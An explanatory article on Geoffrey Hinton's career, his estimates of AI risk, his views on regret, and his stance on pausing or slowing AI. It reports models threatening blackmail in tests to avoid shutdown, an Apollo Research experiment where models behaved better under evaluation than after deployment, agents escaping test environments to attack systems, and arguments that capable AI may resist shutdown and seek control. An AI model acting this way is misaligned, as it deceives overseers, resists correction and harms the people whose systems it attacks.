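# Geoffrey Hinton on continuing AI research despite its risks, and whether researchers should stop

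## Geoffrey Hinton and the question of whether to stop

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and cognitive psychologist, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, and one of the inventors of the methods behind modern artificial intelligence (AI). Journalists often call him the "godfather of AI". He thinks the technology he helped create may destroy humanity, and since 2023 he has devoted much of his time to warning people about it. Yet he believes nobody can stop its development, and he has said he would do his own work again. His position has puzzled some people who share his fears, because many working researchers face the question of whether someone who believes AI could kill everyone should keep making it more powerful.

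### Career

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple nodes, each holding a number, connected so that they influence one another. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in its *Press release* (2024) on that year's Nobel Prize in Physics that training makes some connections stronger and others weaker. Training continues until the network gives useful results, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows.

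Neural networks were a minority approach for much of Hinton's career. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, remembers him as an obscure scientist in a field that mostly tried to make machines reason by manipulating symbols, much as a mathematician does. Hinton recalls that the field's journals more or less refused to print papers on neural networks.

In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published a paper that popularised backpropagation, still the standard way to train neural networks. The network produces an answer, and a program measures how far it is from the right one. The program then works backwards through the layers, calculates how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions the errors become small. Seppo Linnainmaa had described the underlying mathematics in 1970, Paul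 Werbos had proposed using it on neural networks in 1974, and Hinton credits Rumelhart with the basic idea in the 1986 work. So the method would probably have been developed without Hinton, though perhaps later.

The approach won over the field in 2012. Hinton and two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network with 650,000 nodes and 60 million adjustable values that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It won that year's ImageNet challenge, a leading contest in image recognition. Google then paid $44 million for the small company the three had founded (Confino, 2024, *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*). Hinton worked at Google from 2013 to 2023 alongside his university post. Sutskever later helped found OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

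Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. In 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize with the physicist John Hopfield. The Academy singled out Hinton's Boltzmann machine, a network from the 1980s that learns to recognise characteristic features in data. By then he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. The audience for his warnings has grown since. A photograph with KUAR's *The 'godfather' of AI on where the technology is headed* (2026) shows him addressing a briefing for US senators at the Capitol in September 2026.

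### The danger he has in mind

Hinton sorts the risks of AI into two groups. In the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), recorded in Stockholm shortly before the Nobel ceremony, he listed harms that come from people misusing the technology, including faked videos, cyberattacks and engineered viruses. His other worry is that people will lose control of AI. Hinton (2024), in *Banquet speech*, described an existential threat from "digital beings that are more intelligent than ourselves" and added, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." Such a system is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet. In December 2024, Hinton put the chance of AI becoming smarter than people within 4 to 19 years at about even.

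Hinton argues that engineers write the program that tells a network how to learn, but the finished system takes its structure from the data, so its makers do not know exactly how it will behave. He expects companies and armies to want systems that can pursue a goal on their own. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over one's surroundings, and impossible to reach after a shutdown, so a capable system may come to seek control and resist shutdown even though no programmer intended either. Digital systems can also share learning in a way people cannot, because whatever one copy of a model learns, all the other copies can have at once. Hinton sees little precedent for a less intelligent party controlling a more intelligent one. The only good example he can think of is a baby controlling its mother, which took a lot of evolution to produce. He told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’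 of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that a superintelligent system "could easily get rid of us" if it saw people as an obstacle to its goals.

Much of this is conjecture about machines that do not exist. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reports that, for evidence from existing models, Hinton points to safety tests in which they threatened to blackmail people who meant to turn them off. These tests show that current models can make such threats, but not that a stronger model would do so outside a test or get away with it. Hinton does not claim certainty. In the Stockholm interview, he said that people who say everything will be fine are crazy, and so are people who think an AI takeover is inevitable.

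### The 10 to 20 per cent estimate

Hinton's often-quoted estimate of the risk from AI is 10 to 20 per cent. He gave it on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024 as the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades, according to Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024). He had earlier suggested 10 per cent, with no date attached. In April 2025 he used the same range for a different event, AI taking control away from people, and called it a "wild guess", according to Nolan's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (2025). That July, he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20 per cent, in a public conversation covered in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025).

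An AI takeover, a catastrophe and human extinction are different events. An AI system could take control and leave people alive, and a catastrophe can fall well short of extinction. A careful forecaster would give the three events different probabilities. Hinton gives them nearly the same one, which suggests that his number reflects a general level of alarm rather than a calculation.

He has more or less said this himself. On Australian radio in September 2026, he said an honest estimate would be well above 1 per cent and well below 99, and that nobody knows what figure to give. In October, Alpañés (2026) quoted him in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* as saying that he is not a "doomer" and sees a 1 per cent chance that AI will destroy us. That is a tenth of the low end of his usual range and below the minimum he had given five weeks earlier. In November, he told Kennedy that there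 was a "significant chance" of extermination but gave no number.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked the 10 to 20 per cent figure as "not grounded on science". That seems a fair description of the number. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports Hinton's answer that he is not predicting anything specific, and that a person who hears of a 10 per cent possibility that a bus will crash does not get on it. His point holds even if the figure is quite imprecise, because the sensible choice is the same at 5 per cent as at 30. It is weaker if the trip is valuable enough, and Hinton does expect large benefits from AI. At the press conference described in the University of Toronto's *In his words Geoffrey Hinton reflects on his Nobel Prize win*, he said he was convinced that they would come in health care. The comparison is also incomplete, because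 a passenger can avoid the crash by staying off the bus, whereas a researcher who resigns from an AI company remains exposed to whatever the company builds.

### What there is to stop

Capability research aims to improve what AI systems can do, whatever its effect on safety. AlexNet is a clear example. Hinton has said he used to think that superintelligence was a long way off and that "the problem for now is just to make these more intelligent", which is a good description of capability research.

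Safety research aims to make AI systems controllable, well-behaved or better understood. Wright describes a 2024 example from Apollo Research, which tests AI models. The researchers planted a fake internal memo where models would find it while doing an assigned task. According to the memo, the model was still under evaluation, and its developer would not deploy it if it failed. The models also learned that the evaluators wanted behaviour that conflicted with the models' basic instructions. Several models went along with the evaluators more often during the evaluation than after deployment. The experiment gave developers a reason to distrust good behaviour in a test, without making any model more capable.

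Some research advances both safety and capability. Hinton compares training a chatbot to bringing up a child: a parent can reward good behaviour and punish bad, but the main control is to demonstrate good behaviour for the child to copy. This sort of training makes a model less likely to abuse its users or help with a crime. It also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is a large part of what makes a chatbot worth paying for. It is therefore hard to say what a researcher who improves this training would have to stop doing if she gave up capability research.

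Hinton said in October 2024 that he did not plan to do much more "frontier research" and would spend his time urging people to work on safety, according to the Canadian radio station CJME. In CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he also suggested that companies devote about a third of their computing power to safety research. He still does some experiments. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview from 6 October 2026, he discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with one of OpenAI's GPT models, which designed and ran the experiment within minutes. The work would once have taken a week. This is very different from working at a frontier company, one that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

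"Stopping" can also refer to what a whole industry does, through either a pause or a slowdown. A pause halts the training of more capable AI systems, for a time or until a condition is met. In a slowdown, companies continue development at a deliberately lower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan in September 2026 that is a slowdown, because companies would go on training better models. As Wood summarises it, outside evaluators would work inside the companies, and leading companies in democratic countries would agree on safety benchmarks and on limits to how fast capabilities advance. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come after that. Amodei conceded that the agreement between companies would need government help, including exemptions from antitrust law. Hinton called Amodei's warning sensible. A person can support such a plan while rejecting a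 pause, or think the plan far too weak.

### Four questions

Arguments about Hinton tend to run together four questions:

- Does he regret his past work?
- Can anyone stop the development of AI?
- Should it be stopped?
- Should an individual researcher withdraw, that is, give up capability research by resigning, refusing a task or changing field?

Regret here concerns the choices Hinton made over several decades with the knowledge he had at the time, and it is easy to confuse with a judgment about how things turned out. Hinton said of AI, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it", a remark TechRadar used for the headline of its November 2026 article *It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. Someone can believe this of an invention and still think the inventor acted reasonably, if the inventor had no good grounds to expect the harm.

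Whether anyone can stop AI is a prediction about companies, governments and the money at stake, while deciding if it should be stopped requires judging which course would be best, taking into account the medicines and other benefits that a halt would delay. Hinton kept the two questions apart in the October interview, according to Huxiu. He said that AI will not stop, and that developers should have to prove a frontier model safe before releasing it, as drug companies must with a new medicine.

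Whether an individual researcher should withdraw depends on what her work adds, who would replace her, and what she could do instead. It also depends on whether taking part in something dangerous is wrong even when abstaining changes nothing. Hinton put a version of this choice to Kennedy when he asked whether one would join a company like Anthropic, which worries more about safety than its rivals, in the hope that it gets there first, "Or would you just try and slow everything down anyway?" Someone could do both, since the first is a choice of employer and the second is a policy. Amodei, for example, runs a frontier company and calls for a slowdown.

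A petroleum geologist who joined an oil company in 1970 might not regret it, because she knew nothing then about climate change and people needed fuel. She might be sure that the world will go on pumping oil for decades, whatever anyone says, and still think that it ought to stop. She might also resign because she no longer wants to take part in it. These positions are consistent with one another, and they would still be consistent if she had stayed on to work on preventing leaks.

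Moving from one answer to the next requires a further premise. "Nobody can stop this" supports "so I may as well carry on" only if contributing to a harm is wrong solely because of the difference the contribution makes. "This should stop" supports "so I should resign" only if the person who believes it couldn't do more good by staying. What can be done and what should be done are more closely linked, because it makes little sense to demand the impossible, but someone who thinks a complete halt is impossible can still ask for a slowdown.

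## What Hinton says about his own work and regret

Since Hinton left Google in 2023, interviewers have repeatedly asked him whether he regrets helping to create AI. His answer has barely changed, although journalists have reported it both as a confession and as a denial. A remark he made in 2015 is harder to reconcile with his later answers.

### The exchange with Nick Bostrom

In 2015 Hinton gave the keynote at a conference on AI at the Royal Society in London. Another speaker was Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who had argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) described a conversation between the two men as the conference was ending.

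Hinton said he did not expect AI for decades, "no sooner than 2070". He must have meant human-level AI, since he was already building less capable systems. He also put himself "in the camp that is hopeless", and Bostrom asked whether he thought AI would not be a cause for good. "I think political systems will use it to terrorize people," Hinton answered. He believed that agencies such as the US National Security Agency were already trying to abuse similar technology. Bostrom then asked why he was doing the research. Smiling awkwardly, Hinton said he could offer "the usual arguments", but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

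The phrase recalls J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 government hearing on his security clearance, he said that a scientist who sees something "technically sweet" goes ahead with it. He added that scientists argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded in making it. People still quote the line to describe how curiosity can lead researchers to disregard a moral question. Khatchadourian noticed the similarity, and Hinton probably intended it, since The New York Times reported in 2023 that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous. The newspaper also reported that he had stopped doing so.

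Hinton's answer explains why he did the work but doesn't justify it, and he doesn't seem to have thought otherwise. Whatever "the usual arguments" were, he told Bostrom they were not his real reason.

Curiosity did not always determine what Hinton did. According to The Jordan Times' *Geoffrey Hinton, soft-spoken godfather of AI* (2024), he was unwilling to take money from the US military, then the biggest funder of his kind of research, and the Canadian government supported his work instead. So he was ready to give up funding to keep his work away from people he thought might misuse it, but he continued the research itself.

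Khatchadourian also asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones, though he allowed for the baby and its mother, the exception he still cites today. This was an unusual thing for a leading researcher to say at the time. Another had told the press that he didn't worry about dangerous AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. By 2015, Hinton already had both of the worries he is now famous for, misuse by people and loss of control, but he thought loss of control was at least half a century away.

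### Leaving Google and the "normal excuse"

The New York Times published an interview with Hinton on 1 May 2023, as he was leaving Google. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reported its main points the same day. Hinton said it was hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from using AI for bad things, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have".

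Philosophers would call this a replaceability argument, the claim that refusing to do a piece of work changes little because someone else would do it. Hinton's wording is strange for someone defending himself. By calling his reason an excuse, he admits it may not be a very good one, and he presumably feels bad about something if he needs to console himself. In 2015 he had dismissed the usual arguments, but eight years later he was relying on one of the most common, that "somebody else would have" done the work.

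By then he had changed his estimate of when advanced AI would arrive. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* reports that he told the Times he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. In March 2023 he told CBS that general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less.

Hinton later told the Chinese technology publisher Jany Hejuan Zhao that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving Google anyway, but had timed his departure so that he could speak freely to the Times (*Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Zhao 2025). Many people took his departure as a protest, but he had no quarrel with Google, which he described in 2023 as a "proper steward" of the technology. His resignation is therefore poor evidence that he thought it wrong to work there, and it does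 not show that he would have given up capability research for reasons of conscience if he had been 45.

Some later reports of Hinton's regret also dropped a qualification. The Times had written that part of him regretted his life's work, paraphrasing him rather than quoting him. MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site, kept "part of him" in one sentence but left it out of the sentence before. Prakash's headline omitted it: Hinton "says he regrets his life's work". By October 2024, The Daily Beast was stating the unqualified regret as fact in its headline *'Godfather of AI' Who Regretted His Life's Work Wins Nobel Prize*.

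### The Nobel Prize

When the question of regret came up again after he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, Hinton said, "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again." He added that he worried the overall result might be "systems more intelligent than us that eventually take control". The Jordan Times, which carried an AFP report, presented him as speaking of regret rather than success. The Independent's *Nobel Prize in Physics awarded to ‘godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton* presented the same words as a sign that he was proud of his work. Neither reading is quite right, since someone can say he would make the same choice again without being proud of it, and can worry about its results without regretting it.

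Hinton was more precise at a press conference in Stockholm on 7 December, which the Canadian Press covered in a report published by rdnewsnow, *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024). He said he had no guilty regret, which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you should not do. He repeated that he would do the same again in the same circumstances. But he also said it "might have been unfortunate", because superintelligence was coming faster than he had thought, and "I wish I’d thought about safety earlier".

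The report's opening statement that Hinton "doesn't regret the work" is stronger than what he said. He denied one kind of regret but expressed another two sentences later.

Hinton had been more specific about his regret the day before, in the *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, where he says he would like to have been concerned about the existential threat sooner. He mentions Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In the early 1950s Turing wrote only about a sentence on what would follow once machines became smarter than people, and Hinton reads this as implying that we would be finished. Hinton says he ignored this because most people don't think about such a problem until it gets close. That is surely true of most people, but it is a little odd coming from someone who had discussed the problem with a reporter nine years before. He may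 mean that he had thought of it as an interesting puzzle rather than something he had to deal with.

### "A week or two"

Hinton gave his fullest answer in a December 2025 interview with Zhao, who asked whether he regretted pushing AI into such a dangerous situation. He repeated that he had no guilty regret. He said that when he was helping to develop AI, he thought it would be "mainly good", with great benefits for productivity, health care and education, and he "wasn’t very aware of the risks". Knowing what he knew then, he said, he would do the same again. But he said it was very unfortunate that AI was coming faster than expected and that there might not be time to work out how to live with it, adding, "So in that sense, I regret a bit that."

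He then argued that his own part was small. He said the media like to attribute an invention to one person, and that in science this is nearly always nonsense. He considered Newton and Einstein exceptions, because things would have taken much longer without them. In his own absence, he said, "things might have been delayed a week or two".

The first published account of this interview, Sun (2025), differs from the transcript in what Hinton says about guilt. Sun quotes him as saying that he wasn't very aware of the risks "and so I don't feel guilty". In the transcript he breaks off after "I don't feel" and starts a new sentence. A minute later he says he doesn't feel "that guilty", because his absence would have made little difference. "That guilty" may be only a figure of speech. But Sun's tidied version makes Hinton's limited awareness of the risks the whole reason he doesn't feel guilty,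 whereas in the transcript he finishes the thought only after mentioning the other researchers.

Hinton gave the estimate again on BBC *Newsnight* on 20 January 2026, when Paddy O'Connell asked him whether he would undo developing AI. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unsigned summary of the interview, he said no, because others would have developed it without him and he "may have sped it up by a week or so". He also said he was "very sad" about what AI had become.

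Hinton has offered no calculation for the two-week figure, and he probably means it as a modest way of saying "not much". It is hard to reconcile with his remark to Zhao that perhaps a hundred people worldwide were working on such ideas 20 or 40 years ago, so each had a reasonable chance of finding a good one. In a group that small, losing a leading member might delay progress by more than two weeks. His guess cannot settle whether somebody else would have done the work, which is a question about the history of the field.

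He at least applies the argument to credit as well as blame. He and the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski developed the Boltzmann machine together, and agreed in the 1980s to split the money if only one of them won a Nobel Prize for it. When Hinton won, he offered Sejnowski his half. Sejnowski refused because the award was partly for later work, and they used the money to set up a prize for young researchers in his name.

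Hinton also still feels the attraction he described to Bostrom. When Zhao asked what a young AI researcher should do today, Hinton recommended safety research, then said that, as a matter of intellectual curiosity, it would be exciting to look for another idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Such an idea would be a major advance in capabilities. He discouraged the search only because hundreds of thousands of clever people are now looking, so any one of them is unlikely to succeed.

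### "Better off never developing it"

In November 2026 Hinton went further, telling the Guardian of AI, "It might be that we would have been better off never developing it" (quoted in TechRadar). Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, connects the remark with a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked company and government systems. Hinton expected worse soon, perhaps an attack on power supplies that temporarily brings down the financial system.

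The sentence contains two hedges, "might" and "would", and its subject is "we". Hinton was talking about humanity's decision to develop AI, if there ever was one, and he did not say that he should have stayed out of it. Landymore jokingly calls him one of the most disappointed parents of all time, but Hinton rejects the idea that AI is his child.

The remark is compatible with what Hinton said on *Newsnight* ten months earlier, though it looks like a reversal. He said then that he would not undo AI because others would have built it anyway, which was an answer about his own contribution. He can believe that history would have been almost the same without him and also that it might have been happier without AI.

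Hinton has become more pessimistic about the outcome of his work. In December 2024 he said his work might have been unfortunate because superintelligence was coming too soon, which suggests that a slower arrival would have been fine. By November 2026 he was willing to consider that AI should never have arrived. His view of his own conduct did not change in that time.

### Guilt and agent-regret

Hinton recognises guilt only where a person knew at the time that the act was wrong. This leaves out people who did not know but should have found out. A doctor who prescribes a drug without asking about allergies may not know she is doing anything wrong, but if the patient dies, few people, probably including her, would accept her ignorance as a full defence. Hinton's wish that he had thought about safety earlier could be an admission of this kind of fault or ordinary hindsight, and he hasn't said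 which. His mention of Turing makes the first reading more likely, because Turing's warning was in print before Hinton began his career.

A person can wish that AI did not exist without feeling guilty about it. A bus driver, for example, could agree with everything in the Guardian interview and feel no responsibility for AI.

In his essay "Moral Luck" (1976), the philosopher Bernard Williams used the term "agent-regret" for a feeling people have about harm they themselves caused, which is distinct from guilt and from a bystander's sorrow. He imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something that no spectator feels, even one sitting beside him in the cab, because he killed the child. He may want to make amends, although he owes none. Other people will rightly tell him that it wasn't his fault and try to help him see the accident as a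 spectator would, but Williams thought we would have doubts about a driver who came to see it that way too easily.

Agent-regret does not require a person to think he should have acted differently, so someone can feel it and still say "I would do the same again". Hinton came closest to expressing it in 2023, when he spoke of consoling himself, since a spectator needs no consolation for what other people have built. His comments to Zhao two years later are closer to a spectator's regret, because anyone might be sorry that AI is arriving too fast. The "week or two" moves him towards a spectator's view, roughly as kind words do for the driver, except that Hinton supplies it himself. A critic who has read Williams might say that he adopts that view rather quickly.

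That would be somewhat unfair, because one driver killed the child, whereas most of what Hinton fears has not happened, and thousands of people would share the responsibility if it did. He can also still do something about it. He told Zhao that he now sees his mission as warning people rather than doing more research. He has not called this making amends, but someone with agent-regret might do the same, and it is probably better evidence of how he feels than the adjectives he chose in an interview.

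Most of his statements are consistent, since a person can be sorry about an invention without thinking he was wrong to work on it. His statements about what he knew, and when, are harder to reconcile.

### The years after 2015

Hinton's remark "In the same circumstances, I would do the same again" defends his choice only if his beliefs at the time made it reasonable. Otherwise it is close to a truism, because the same man with the same beliefs would make the same choice. His beliefs plainly did make it reasonable in 1986, when neural networks could do very little, most experts thought that would never change, and Hinton wanted to know how the brain learns. The same is largely true of 2012, when AlexNet sorted photographs. The defence seems weaker for his later years at Google, where he stayed for about eight years after telling Bostrom what he expected governments to do with AI.

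Hinton's account of those years to Zhao is hard to believe as it stands. He may well have thought in the 1980s that AI would be "mainly good", but when Bostrom asked him in 2015 whether it would be a cause for good, he answered that political systems would use it to terrorise people. The evidence for this is one short conversation that one reporter wrote down, and some of it sounds like gallows humour. But because it dates from the time, it is a better guide to his thinking in 2015 than his memory a decade later.

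His long forecast cannot excuse him here, because he thought intelligence agencies were already trying to misuse such technology. He could say he expected the medical and other benefits to outweigh the abuse. That would be a respectable argument, and it may have been one of the "usual" ones, but it assumes he knew the dangers, and he has since defended himself on the grounds that he did not. He might still truthfully deny guilty regret, since a person can expect others to misuse their work without believing it is wrong to do it. But when Bostrom asked for his reason, he named the pleasure of discovery and set the justifications aside.

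Hinton is in a much stronger position on loss of control. If AI could not match people before 2070, as he forecast in 2015, the world had 55 years to learn how to control it, and improving image recognition in the meantime would have seemed harmless. By his own account, he began to speak out within months of shortening that forecast. He had also already done his most influential work, on backpropagation and AlexNet, by 2015, so any blame for the later years concerns the less important part of his contribution.

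But the forecast was too confident, even by the standards of the day. Khatchadourian describes a poll of AI researchers by Bostrom in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050. Richard Sutton, a prominent Canadian computer scientist, put the chance of it arriving by 2030 at 25 per cent. Hinton's "No sooner than 2070" ruled out both dates. He now says that predicting AI is like driving in fog, where you can see a year or two ahead but ten years is "much too far", and he told Zhao that ten years ago he would have said today's chatbots were 30 years away. If he is right, a 55-year forecast was not a sound basis for a decision.

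A long wait also helps only if somebody uses it to work on safety. In January 2015, a meeting in Puerto Rico produced an open letter calling for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk pledged $10 million in grants for such work. Hinton was one of many prominent researchers who signed the letter. He did not turn to safety research himself, though he could have done so without resigning from any position. So when he says he wishes he had thought about safety earlier, his self-criticism seems fair.

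Hinton's defence that he did not know the risks applies to much of his own work, but not to someone who joins a frontier company today after hearing his warnings. That person would have to rely on the other half of his answer, that somebody else would do the work if they did not, and Hinton called that an excuse when he first used it.

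## What Hinton says about stopping or slowing AI

Hinton plays down his own part in AI by saying that others would have built it without him. He also said, in May 2023 and again in October 2026, that companies will go on developing it whatever he or anyone else says. His view of what people should do about this has changed more. He rejected a pause in 2023 and a slowdown in early 2024. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and by the autumn of 2026 he was praising a plan to slow down.

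### Why he would not sign the pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on dangers from new technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bengio signed it and Hinton did not. He explained why in several interviews and a post on Twitter after he left Google, but he did not set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

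1. AI will bring large benefits, above all in medicine.
2. Companies compete with one another, and so do countries, so none will stop while its rivals carry on.
3. Nobody could check whether China had stopped.
4. AI development will therefore continue.
5. Since it will continue, people should put comparable resources into making it safe.

In his post of 5 May 2023, Hinton wrote that AI has "so much possible benefit" that development should continue, with "comparable resources" going to safety (Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*). Two days earlier, at a conference run by MIT Technology Review, he had said that AI's uses in fields like medicine make it hard to stop (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*). Someone who thinks AI's dangers outweigh its medical benefits could still agree with that prediction, because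 hospitals and drug companies will pay for AI anyway.

Hinton told the conference that in a capitalist system you can't stop Google competing with Microsoft, and he thought rivalry between the United States and China made AI development just as inevitable. He did not blame Google for competing.

He brought up China again on CNN that week. In BigDATAwire's *AI Threat 'Like Nuclear Weapons,' Hinton Says*, he explains that he didn't sign the letter because "if people in America stopped, people in China wouldn't", and because it is very hard to verify whether people are doing the work. In July 2025, Richard Dearlove, a former head of the British intelligence service MI6, suggested to him that AI needed a global treaty like those on nuclear arms. In the transcript, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton replies that nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things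 up, whereas AI is mostly good, so countries will want it. He adds that inspectors would need access to all of another country's servers, and no country would let them in because they could then see everything. "I don't think there's any chance that we'll stop the development of AI," he said.

Yet he has long thought that rival countries could cooperate against an AI takeover. He told CNN that the United States and China should be able to agree to prevent one, because everyone would lose, as in a nuclear war. He reminded Dearlove that the Americans and the Soviets had worked together to prevent nuclear war. This is consistent with his pessimism about a halt, because a country that secretly broke a halt would get ahead of its rivals. One that secretly withheld a method for making AI friendly would gain much less, since a takeover that began elsewhere would harm it too. So an agreement to share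 safety research should need far less inspection than an agreement to stop.

Hinton told Wired in May 2023 that he had never said AI should be stopped, despite headlines suggesting he had. BigDATAwire gave a similar impression when it ended an article by describing him as working to "reverse the progress" he had helped to make, even though the same article quoted him as doubting that anyone can stop progress in AI.

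Hinton was less consistent on whether stopping would be a good idea if it were possible. According to Daniel, Hinton told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", which is a judgment about feasibility. Brown paraphrases him as telling the conference that stopping might be rational but that expecting it was naive. Two days later he posted that development should continue. Perhaps he meant that stopping would be rational for someone who cared only about the existential risk. Either way, his main objection to the letter was that it would not work.

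By February 2024 he had a further objection. "I don't think we can solve it by slowing down," he told a conference in Toronto, explaining why he had not signed. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can’t be slowed down, Hinton says*, report him as saying that a slowdown was no longer feasible because the economic incentives were too strong, but that is their paraphrase. The sentence they quote is about whether slowing down would help, and a slowdown could be feasible yet solve nothing if companies wasted the extra time. Hinton wanted a "huge effort" to protect AI from bad actors and to train it to be more benevolent.

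The argument also assumes that safety research can succeed. In the same week as his post about comparable resources, Hinton told the MIT conference that he was not sure there was a solution. If there is none, spending on safety will achieve little, and the case for continuing has to rest on the benefits of AI and the claim that nobody can stop.

### What he supported instead

While rejecting a pause, Hinton supported other measures, some of them quite strict. At the end of May 2023, he was the first signatory of a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, the organisers hoped to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks. The statement did not commit its signatories to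 any policy. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, and their companies continued to train more capable models.

A year later he backed a more specific proposal. A University of Oxford press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), lists him as a co-author of "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper in *Science*. The paper called for companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This gave a minimum figure for Hinton's "comparable resources", though a company that spent exactly a third would still have twice as much for its other AI research.

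Hinton and his co-authors also wrote that governments must be prepared to halt development of exceptionally capable systems in response to worrying capabilities. Three months earlier, he had told his Toronto audience that slowing down would not solve the problem. The paper had about two dozen authors, and Hinton may not have agreed with every sentence, but by putting his name to it he at least accepted in principle that a government might order a company to stop.

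In Toronto he had asked regulators to restrict the release of large models. A company can keep a model on its own computers and let customers send it questions, or it can publish the model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), which journalists often call "open-sourcing". Once the weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further, including to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot take it back. Hinton compared this to being able to "buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops, because bad actors can adapt the models for "all sorts of bad things".

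His objection to the pause letter also applies to this proposal. If American companies withheld their weights, Chinese companies could still publish theirs. A limit on releasing weights would at least be easier to verify than a limit on training, because a company can train a model in secret.

In August 2024, Hinton also backed a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed it the following month.

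### The call to prohibit superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, and this time Hinton signed. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that companies could do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it.

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months on every system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The 2025 statement covers only superintelligence and has no end date. Companies could still build AI that reads medical scans or helps design drugs, so Hinton could sign it without giving up most of the benefits he expects, though he might lose any that only a superintelligence could provide.

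Three months before he signed, he told One Decision that the only hope was to work out how to develop a benevolent superintelligent AI. That view is consistent with supporting the prohibition, because researchers could keep studying how to make AI benevolent while it lasted, and if they succeeded, that would be a reason to lift it.

His signature is harder to reconcile with his reason for not signing the pause letter in 2023, which was that companies and countries would carry on regardless and nobody could check on them. A prohibition on superintelligence faces the same obstacles. He may think it is easier to achieve than a halt to AI in general, since it would restrict less.

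He may also have come to see more value in demands that governments are unlikely to meet. In the July interview he said that the public has to counter the pressure big technology companies put on politicians. He compared this with climate change, where politicians needed public pressure before they could stand up to the oil companies. A statement with many well-known signatories can add to public pressure even if no government adopts it. In 2023 he had judged the pause letter by whether it would work, and by that test he probably would not have signed this statement either.

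The word "controllably" is also hard to reconcile with Hinton's other views. In November 2026, *Firing Line*, a programme on the American public broadcaster PBS, interviewed him. According to a Chinese translation, 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he said that people will not be able to stay in charge of systems much cleverer than themselves. He hopes instead for AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. A baby may be safe with its mother, but it does not control her by giving orders she must obey. If the statement requires that kind of control, Hinton should expect the prohibition to be permanent, but if it requires only that people be safe, his proposal might eventually satisfy it. He has not said which meaning he had in mind.

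### The turn towards a slowdown

Hinton moved closer to supporting a slowdown in September 2026. Two days after Amodei published his plan, Hinton told Australia's ABC Radio that the warning was sensible. The reporter, Wood, paraphrased him as adding that it would be foolish to build systems more intelligent than people until someone had worked out how to control them. Wood wrote that Hinton had "joined the calls" for companies to slow down, which seems a fair description given what Amodei was asking for.

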